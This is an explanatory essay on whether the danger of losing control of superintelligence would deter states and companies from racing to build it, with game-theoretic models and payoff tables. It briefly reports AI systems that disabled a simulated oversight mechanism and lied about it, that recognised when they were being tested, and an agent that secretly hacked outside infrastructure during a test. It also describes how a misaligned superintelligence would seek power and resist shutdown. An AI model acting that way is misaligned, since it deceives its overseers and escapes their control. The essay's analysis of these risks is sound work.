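# Does the difficulty of controlling advanced AI deter states and groups from racing for it?

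## What is the argument that an uncontrollable AI is not worth racing for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all aim to build AGI, and superintelligence could follow soon after. Some strategists believe that the first country to build such systems could dominate the rest. That prospect can set off a race in which rivals accept more risk to develop AI faster.

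Some researchers think the difficulty of controlling advanced AI should stop the race to build it. They reason that a superintelligence nobody can control would be useless as a weapon and ruinous to build, so even a thoroughly selfish government or company should leave it alone. If they are right, the danger itself would help restrain development, as treaties and threats do for other weapons.

### Control, loss of control and deterrence

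Loss of control means that an AI acts against its builders' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines it more strictly, requiring that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The word "anyone" matters when the subject is power, because if a spy steals a model and directs it, the weapon passes from its builder to the spy's employer. The race has no winner only if no person directs the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

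Deterrence by punishment relies on a threat to retaliate, as when a government leaves its neighbour's cities alone because it expects missiles in return. Deterrence by denial makes an act unlikely to succeed, as when an army stays away from a border it cannot break through. Self-deterrence requires no threat from a rival, because the actor's own weapon or project would harm it. A commander might hold back poison gas, for example, for fear that the wind will blow it over his own trenches. President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 may be a historical case of self-deterrence.

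### The argument in steps

1. States and companies want superintelligence chiefly for the power it would give them.
2. A superintelligence gives its builder power only if the builder can control it.
3. Nobody will be able to control a superintelligence.
4. Its builder therefore gains no power, and the prize is empty.
5. A superintelligence that nobody can stop would ruin its builder along with everyone else.
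6. A self-interested actor therefore has good reason not to build one.

The argument gives two reasons not to race: the winner would gain nothing it could use, and the AI could ruin everyone, including the winner. The first resembles deterrence by denial, except that the obstacle is the technology itself rather than an enemy's defenses. It is a weak deterrent on its own, since governments and companies often spend heavily on long shots when failure would cost them only money. The second makes this a case of self-deterrence, because the racers would hold back for fear of what their own AI could do to them.

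Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give the standard explanation of why an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm its builder too. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, more resources and a better chance of survival, so a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have an incentive to gather all of these and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Even without malice, it would harm people by using up things they depend on, and the builder's compatriots depend on the same things as everybody else. A state that controlled a superintelligence might place itself above all other states, but if the system escaped control, they write, it "might itself become the hierarch".

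The extent of the ruin is less settled. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, and that outcomes range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. A ruler who expects humanity to survive has less to fear than one who expects extinction, although rulers also have the most power to lose.

The second step also has a gap, because it depends on both control and alignment failing. Researchers distinguish controlling a system from aligning it, which means giving it goals that match people's interests and that it will keep as it grows more capable. A government might hope for a superintelligence that it could not stop but that shared its aims. The argument's proponents generally expect alignment to fail too.

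### Tegmark's claim that self-interest is enough

The strongest form of the argument comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme technological risks. His *The Hopium Wars* (2024) responds to the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies scales up AI quickly, keeps chips from its adversaries and turns its lead into military superiority. Tegmark replies that this would be what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. Euronews (2024) quoted him as saying: "If you manage to go extinct who cares if you're Chinese, French, or American".

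Tegmark expects that the United States and China could each adopt safety standards without first agreeing a treaty, "purely out of national self-interest", as both already do for other products. Neither government gains by letting a domestic company build something that would overthrow it. The standards would keep a country's own companies from deploying AGI until they could show that it was controllable, and would also cover the development of systems that might escape control. In his account, international cooperation comes later, once both countries have restrained their own companies and want everyone else to do the same. He also argues that countries would give up little by abstaining, because "tool AI", his term for controllable AI, could supply nearly all the benefits people now hope for. In November 2024 he predicted that both governments would in fact step in, according to Web Summit's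 *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*.

A government that is certain any superintelligence would ruin it, whoever built it, has no reason to build one. Building would bring ruin if its rival held back and would change nothing if the rival went ahead, so the government can abstain without a promise from anyone. But abstaining does not help either if the rival goes ahead, and a government with even a slight hope of controlling its own system would then prefer to build. Formal models of the race calculate how much hope it takes, but even without them it is clear that Tegmark's claim is strongest when the government is close to certain of ruin, and that the rival's behaviour matters again once there is doubt.

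Tegmark also writes that a Western race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one. This seems to conflict with his claim that each country would abstain whatever the other did. Both can be true only if leaders do not yet accept that the race is suicidal. His claim about abstaining is therefore best read as describing what governments would do if they understood the danger as he does.

### Unsolved, not solved in time, or impossible

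The third step of the argument, that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, can rest on any of three beliefs, which people often fail to distinguish.

The mildest version of the argument is that control is unsolved today. Bengio and colleagues describe alignment as an open scientific problem. This is a reason to spend more on safety research and to wait before switching on a superintelligence. It is a poor reason to leave the race, and some have used it as a reason to join. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States compete hard for a healthy lead so that it could use part of that lead for alignment work at the critical moment.

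Tegmark holds that people will not solve control in time, because they are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it. He compares this with flight, where engineers found it easier to build a flying machine than a mechanical bird. This is a reason to slow down or pause only until somebody solves the problem, and Tegmark would accept a wait of a couple of decades. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time for alignment research and draws money away from it, which makes Tegmark's prediction more likely to come true. Anyone who expects AGI to arrive late, or safety research to speed up, can reject this prediction and still agree that control is hard.

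The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, goes furthest. In his essay *Control Inversion*, he argues that superintelligent agents would take power from their builders rather than give it to them. He says meaningful control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He calls this level of control over a superintelligence "essentially unattainable", in part because control is a contest and the superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy. If he is right, no lead would be long enough to solve the problem and waiting would not help, so the reason to abstain is permanent. This belief would be the most powerful deterrent, but it is also the hardest to establish because it covers every method that anyone might devise.

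### How hard control looks in 2026

The evidence supports the mildest belief firmly and the other two much less. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities they would need to escape control, but at levels too low to do so. In laboratory tests, models ordered to reach a goal at all costs disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Models also often recognised when they were being tested, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. The same review found that agents could not yet sustain long autonomous operations, but the evidence has changed since. By the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that an experimental agent secretly hacked into several other companies' infrastructure during what was meant to be a controlled test (Democracy Now!, 2026). This falls short of loss of control as defined above,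 but it shows an agent acting outside its builders' intentions in the real world. Experts still disagree about where this leads, and some consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of opinion, conducted in October 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a median chance of 5%, and a mean of 9%, to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A separate question asked about extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, through human inability to control AI. About 51% of those who received it gave at least a 10% chance, but only 47% gave that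 much when a broader question asked about AI causing the same outcome in any way. Since the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, the figures are better read as a rough level of worry than as measurements.

Newer forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from an expert panel in May and June 2026. If progress is slow, the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median estimate is 10%. The question also covered catastrophes that don't involve loss of control.

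These numbers are alarming by the standards of any other industry, but they do not support the argument as set out above. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10% thinks the builders will probably avoid it. To that researcher, racing is a gamble that could end in catastrophe, but the prize still has value.

### When the belief would deter

Even if the danger is as great as Tegmark thinks, it deters an actor only if the actor believes in it, expects to suffer the harm, cares enough about that harm, and thinks that staying out of the race would reduce it.

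Believing that AI could escape human control does not always deter people from racing for it. Tegmark notes that Amodei, Aschenbrenner and others who favour the entente strategy accept that smarter-than-human machines could take over, but unlike him, they predict that they themselves will not lose control. A government can likewise accept the general danger but make an exception for its own laboratory.

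Leaders can easily expect to suffer the harm themselves if it is extinction, but less easily if it is a gradual loss of human influence, which they may expect to happen after they leave office.

Some people would accept losing control of AI, or fear something else more. Tegmark describes a small "replacement" school, in which he includes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that regards smarter machines as worthy successors to humanity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous systems. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that governments might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

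Finally, abstaining has to make a difference. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The whole field might slow down if the United States or China withdrew, but one small company's withdrawal would hardly affect the others. A company that considers itself more careful than its competitors may even conclude that leaving would make matters worse.

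## How likely and how bad must loss of control look before racing stops paying?

A state deciding whether to hold back has to guess what its rival will do. Since 2016, researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of such choices, to work out how great the danger of losing control must be before a selfish state would stop racing. In all their models, a moderate danger can be enough if the rival also holds back. The results differ for a state whose rival is already racing, and in some models no danger is great enough to make that state stop.

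### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher who writes as Ikaxas, illustrates this with two states that could each build a nuclear weapon. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that has the bomb when its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. State 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

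| | State 2 abstains | State 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 abstains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| State 1 builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

State 1 does better by building whether State 2 abstains (1 rather than 0) or builds (−1 rather than −2). State 2 faces the same payoffs, so both build and end at −1, although each would have got 0 if both had abstained.

In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. The post's example is two states that already have missiles and must decide whether to fire. Either can retaliate, but firing destroys some of the enemy's missiles.

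| | State 2 holds fire | State 2 fires |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds fire | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| State 1 fires | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Neither state wants to attack first, because retaliation would leave it with a payoff of −2. But a state that expects an attack does better to attack as well, losing 4 rather than 5. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. An agreement to abstain collapses in a prisoner's dilemma unless something punishes cheating, whereas in a stag hunt neither side wants to cheat and the two mainly need a way to check on each other.

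### The cost at which caution becomes stable

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but encourages its competitors to do the same. Every team scores 0 if there is a disaster. If the race ends safely, the winner scores 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner, so for bitter enemies a rival's victory is as bad as disaster. The model cannot treat disaster as worse than a bitter enemy's victory, which is a serious restriction if disaster might mean extinction. Later modellers dropped this restriction.

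In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a cautious and an accelerated path to AGI. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from the catastrophes that acceleration makes more likely, including war and misuse as well as loss of control.

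Suppose the rival is cautious. Caution is then worth 0.5A + 0.5B, and accelerating is worth (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the gap between first and second place. If c is smaller than this product, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is larger, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

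If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The gap between A and B is 8, so the switch comes at c = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The table shows one country's payoff at three levels of danger.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, its rival is cautious | 6.6 | 4.6 | −92.4 |
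| It is cautious, its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 | −95.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 | −94 |

A 10% chance of a harm worth 16, twice the gap between first and second place, is enough to produce an expected harm of 1.6. Two countries that trusted each other could therefore stay cautious even if they were far from certain of ruin.

The last column is less encouraging. At c = 100 both countries badly want to avoid a race, yet a country whose rival accelerates still does better by accelerating too (−94 against −95.6). Against a racing rival, caution is worth xA + (1 − x)B − c and acceleration is worth 0.5A + 0.5B − c. Both include the full c because one reckless country creates all the danger, and the other's caution does not reduce it. The c therefore cancels, and accelerating is better by 1.6 at any level of danger.

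In the RAND model, one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, even on the cautious path. The parameter c covers only the extra danger from haste. Tegmark's argument concerns a danger that comes with superintelligence however fast it is built, and a danger equally present on both paths would not affect the choice between them. The model is therefore better suited to studying whether countries would slow down than whether they would stop.

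Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds. Each round has some chance of producing AGI, and countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, those earnings matter more. Each country can then keep the other cautious by threatening to accelerate permanently in response to cheating, provided that they earn more from ordinary AI when both are cautious than when both accelerate. The threat works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

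### Does the chance of doom have to exceed 50%?

Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in 2026 that fear of doom could not deter a race the way fear of nuclear retaliation deters war. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but in the safety movement's view, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival secretly builds one and aligns it, the state that abstained has already lost and cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that the deterrence argument fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

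*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* is a reply to Ash. In its model, W is the gain from winning with an AI under control, D is the loss from doom, and q is the chance that the winner loses control. Losing the race is as bad as winning is good. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get 0. A state that builds while its rival abstains can expect

(1 − q)W − qD,

which is positive only if q is below W/(W + D). Above that level, a state that trusts its rival to abstain does better to abstain too, and the race is a stag hunt. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at W/2W, or 50%, which is close to Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, it comes at W/10W, or 10%.

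| How many times worse doom is than winning is good | Chance of losing control at which the game switches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

If q is roughly 5%, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, mutual restraint is stable for any government that thinks doom is at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. Katja Grace made a similar point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (April 2026), arguing that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly".

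The ratio depends on preferences as much as on evidence. One commenter on the post objected that somebody who imagines using the whole universe's resources to further their own values could see more to gain from victory than to lose from doom. The commenter added that a leader might also hope superintelligence would let them live more or less for ever. Few governments reason in the first way, but the hope of a longer life could appeal to an ageing autocrat or a company founder.

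If both states build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and each can expect −qD. A state that abstains while its rival builds can expect −(1 − q)W − qD. If the rival builds, then, building is better than abstaining by (1 − q)W, which is positive unless q is exactly 1. In that case loss of control is certain, and the state can expect −D whether it builds or abstains.

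Ash's threshold is therefore wrong for anyone who thinks doom is much worse than defeat, but the reply doesn't remove the fear that a rival will build in secret. If the rival is going to build, no value of q makes abstaining the better choice. The post acknowledges this by calling verification and assurance the hard part. In the comments, its author mentions one exception. If a runner-up's AI could also escape and cause doom, a second builder would add to the danger, and abstaining would be better over a range of high values of q.

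### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

These models treat the size of the prize and the danger as separate numbers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two rise together. Advocates of a race, such as Aschenbrenner, assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that if both are true, a race is self-defeating.

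A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in AI ability. If progress were gradual, other states would keep up, or would see defeat coming and intervene. But control would also be hardest after a sudden leap, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on a far stronger one, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones. Losing control would also do more harm, since a system able to defeat every army in the world could defeat its builder's.

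Katzke and Futerman claim that anyone who raises their estimate of the prize must also raise their estimate of the danger, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is. In the RAND model, c would then grow with A. Abraham and colleagues leave out this link and list the omission among their limitations. If c grows faster than A, a bigger prize makes racing less attractive, at least against a cautious rival.

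Aschenbrenner argues that a state with a healthy lead could spend part of it on safety. Katzke and Futerman answer that a clear lead would give a nuclear-armed rival reason to attack the project before it finished, a threat that the later proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would use as a deterrent. The rival might hold off if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. They add that even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home.

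They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. (Their payoff table needs a correction, because it gives a state facing a racer 2 for holding back and 1 for racing, which contradicts their own definition.) They do not need a threshold such as 10% or 50%, because they assume that states want only security. A state that gains nothing by dominating others has W = 0, so W/(W + D) is also zero, and any real danger is reason enough to hold back if its rival does. The threshold is above zero for a government that wants supremacy for its own sake.

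Suspicion can undo even the security-minded version. In their own example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds advanced AI. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States abstains, which it considers just as bad. The United States therefore builds, because 10% is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

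### Why a worse catastrophe may not stop a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way in which each side assumes that the other will deploy AGI if it does not. Deploying costs I. The AI is aligned with probability π, in which case the first to deploy gains V. Otherwise both sides lose D. If the loser gets no share of V, deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so a state deploys whenever πV is greater than I.

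Deploying still leaves the state better off than if nobody had deployed only if πV exceeds I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy even though this condition fails the "suicide region". With I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10, states deploy for any prize V above 2, but the expected payoff is negative if V is below 12. If D rises to 100, the region runs from 2 to 102.

This region grows with the danger, as Tan says, but its lower edge stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe does not draw more states into the race. It also does not keep them out, so more of the racing is irrational for the group as a whole.

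The likelihood of losing control does affect whether states deploy. If π, the chance of keeping control, falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the prize must be worth 10 times the cost of building, rather than twice, before anyone deploys, and as π approaches zero no prize is large enough. This is the "empty prize" from the argument against racing, and it deters a state even when its rival is certain to deploy. But the only deterrent is the cost of building, so if the prize were worth 100 times that cost, a state would hold back only if it put the chance of keeping control below 1%.

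### When caution pays even against a racing rival

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result. Aguirre is one of the co-authors. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after pausing always keeps control, and one that wins after racing keeps it with probability s, which they set at 0.85. Each state's expected payoff is

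P(it wins) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(it loses) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C],

where s₁ is its own chance of keeping control if it wins and s₂ is its rival's. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the cost of losing control on the same scale. W now stands for the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. At W = 1 the winner takes all and a safe loser gets nothing.

Racing also makes victory more likely. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by eᵇ, where the boost b is (1 − s)/σ. Here σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and when it is small, a slight edge decides the contest. With σ = 0.1, the boost is 1.5, so a state that races against an equally capable rival that pauses wins 82% of the time instead of 50%.

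Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds. In both, P is the state's chance of losing when the two sides make the same choice.

- If the rival pauses, pausing pays once C exceeds [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e⁻ᵇ) × P − 1.
- If the rival races, pausing pays once C exceeds [sW/(1 − s)] × (eᵇ − 1) × P − 1.

At parity, with W = 1, these come to about 1.6 and 8.9. The higher figure applies when the rival races. In that case, pausing instead of racing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%, but it also cuts the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%. The 2.7-point drop in risk makes up for the 24-point drop in the chance of winning only if catastrophe is almost nine times as bad as victory is good.

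The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

- In Preemption, both states race. At parity this happens when C is below 1.6.
- In Trust, the game is a stag hunt, and each pauses only if it expects the other to. This covers values of C from 1.6 to 8.9.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause. Above 8.9 each would do so whatever the other did.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

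Subversion can occur only when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both took the same care. Once C passes about 1.4, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the danger therefore restrains only the frontrunner.

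A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds at parity drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then has less effect on who wins.

The group's plain-language essay, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven), claims only that a moratorium can be in a state's self-interest, and accepts that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to benefit from racing. The result also depends on an unusual kind of pause, in which the pausing state can still win and its superintelligence is safe if it does. If pausing meant giving up the race, the state would have no chance of winning and would face the full 15% risk from its rival. C would then cancel out, as it does in the RAND model.

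### Must a more dangerous race be a faster one?

The boost formula depends on the risk that a racing state takes, so it has the strange consequence that a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one.

| Chance that a racing winner loses control | Boost | Pausing pays if the rival pauses and C exceeds | Pausing pays if the rival races and C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
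| 15% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 5 | about 0 | about 73 |
| 50%, with the boost kept at 1.5 | 1.5 | below 0 | 0.7 |

At s = 0.5, a state that races wins 99% of the time against an equally capable rival that pauses, but half of its wins end in catastrophe. Its chance of a safe win is therefore about 50%, the same as if it had paused too, so even a mild dislike of catastrophe is enough to deter it from racing as long as its rival pauses.

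If the rival races, the same extra speed leaves a pausing state with less than a 1% chance of winning, so pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 50% to 49.7%. Catastrophe must be at least about 73 times as bad as victory is good for that reduction to be worth giving up any real chance of winning.

The assumption that taking more risk brings more speed is reasonable if the danger comes from skipped tests and hurried releases. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that haste brings danger because researchers have less time to study systems at each level of ability before stronger ones arrive. But this does not show that greater danger always brings greater speed. If superintelligence is simply very hard to control, a racing state faces a high risk without getting any faster.

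The last row of the table sets the risk at 50% but keeps the boost at 1.5. Pausing against a racer is then better than racing once C exceeds about 0.7, compared with 73 when the risk and the boost move together. This row better fits the argument that control is inherently difficult, and it makes fear look like a much stronger deterrent. But the result still depends on the assumption that a state which pauses and then wins will have solved control. That is plausible if the problem takes time to solve, as Tegmark believes, but not if Aguirre is right that it has no solution.

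### Where the models part company

Holding back against a racing rival is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe enough to outweigh the lower chance of winning. The benefit of holding back is that reduction multiplied by the severity of the catastrophe, so severity makes no difference if the reduction is zero. In the RAND model it is zero, because one racer is enough to bring about the full harm. Abraham and colleagues note that a second racer might add to the risk. In the worked example, caution against a racer would be worthwhile if the second racer added more than 1.6.

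Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how restraint by one side could reduce the danger. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. The firms cannot sustain a safe pace if the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster arrives during a race, is below (1 − g)(α − β). Above that level they can, but racing also remains stable until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

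Above the higher cutoff, a leader does better to slow down for a while, even if its rival never does. The danger depends on the most advanced AI, so when the leader slows down, everyone is safer until the rival catches up. A laggard cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the leader keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh study companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

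| Model | What a state or firm changes by holding back while its rival races | When that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Nothing, because one racer brings the full cost | Never |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nothing, because the rival's AI is just as likely to escape | Never, though it costs nothing if escape is certain |
| Tan | It saves only the cost of building | If keeping control is very unlikely |
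| Roussel and colleagues | A careful winner may replace a reckless one | At parity, if C exceeds about 8.9 |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A leader delays the frontier | If the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α |

Restraint is also worthwhile if a disaster harms only the side that took the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a careful player keeps its modest earnings when a reckless one fails, and reckless play stops being stable once the risk passes about 92%. The assumption that the careful side is spared fits a product recall better than an escaped superintelligence, which could harm both sides.

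The case for self-deterrence is therefore strongest for a frontrunner whose slowdown would delay the most dangerous systems, and weakest for a laggard that expects someone else to build them anyway.

A leader's willingness to hold back even if its rival races can also undermine an agreement to pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader and its rival agree to pause for 36 months, and the leader deters cheating by threatening to resume the race. If racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, even if the rival cheats. Its threat is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers this risk, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. If the initial risk is only 28%, the threat is credible from the first day, but both sides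 gain less from the pause, and at the same monitoring cost the agreement holds for only a few days.

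## What if only some actors believe the danger, or control becomes easier?

The models so far mostly give every racer the same estimate of the danger. Real governments and companies disagree about it, and their estimates will change as researchers get better at controlling AI or fail to. Disagreement can weaken self-deterrence because one unworried builder can undo everyone else's restraint. Progress on control could also weaken it by bringing in actors whom fear had kept out.

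### The most optimistic actor decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles anyway. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic estimate determines what happens to everyone, even if the average estimate is sensible.

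Suppose that a superintelligence project really is too dangerous, and that each actor independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. All n actors judge correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them builds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of actors | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 88% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 97% |
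| 10 | 65% | 97% | 99.9% |

The original argument for the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, so the curse does not depend on greed. It also applies to selfish actors, because self-deterrence depends only on the builder's own judgement of how the project would affect it. A selfish actor also has a prize to gain, so it needs less optimism to go ahead.

The formula assumes the actors' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for AI companies that read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If their mistakes were perfectly correlated, the chance that somebody builds would stay at 10% however many companies there were, but if one built, they all would. The formula also treats the actors as a random sample, but people who think superintelligence is safe are more likely to start a company to build it, which raises p among the people running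 these companies.

A careful actor can correct for the curse by asking what the project would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the true values of projects and the errors in judging them have the same spread. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is more than about half a standard deviation above zero, and with four, the threshold rises to a whole standard deviation. By this reasoning, a laboratory that sees nine capable competitors decline to build should distrust its own confidence. But their restraint is weak evidence, because they may have declined for lack of chips rather than from fear.

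*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. This counts against deference as a remedy more than against the arithmetic behind the curse, which holds for any project that really is harmful.

The curse also affects actors who fully accept the danger. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, take a government that sees a 20% chance of the winner losing control and thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. It would abstain if it were sure that its rival would. If the rival will build anyway with probability r, abstaining is better only while

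(1 − r)qD > (1 − q)W,

where q is the chance of losing control, D the loss from doom and W the gain from winning. With these numbers, r must stay below about 56%. Treat the rest of the field as one rival, and let each member have a 10% chance of misjudging the danger. With five others, r is 41% and the government holds back. With ten, r is 65% and it builds, although it has not changed its mind about the risk at all.

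### Chips, money and talent keep the number small

Few actors can build frontier AI today. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes three frontier companies and treats computing power (chips, data centres and electricity) as the main input. Frontier projects also need experienced engineers and a lot of data. If each builder has a 10% chance of going ahead (p = 10%), the chance that at least one of three does is 27%. With the 72 AGI projects counted in 2020, it would be above 99.9% if all of them could afford to finish.

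Having fewer actors able to build advanced AI helps much less if those who remain are optimistic about the danger. Three companies that each have a 50% chance of misjudging the danger are more likely to include one that builds it than five companies that each have a 30% chance. Export controls and high prices favor actors with money and access to chips, and neither has any obvious connection with caution.

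In Gan's model, a small field has another advantage because each competitor races harder when there are more of them. In his illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If all three followed a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, this would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. If one worried company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan takes the 75% as an input from a forecasting group's worked example, so the difference between the two risks matters more than either figure.

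Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. But the number of companies in his model is fixed. Open publication would help newcomers join the race, and each newcomer would make it more likely that somebody misjudges the danger.

### Shared disasters in the laboratory

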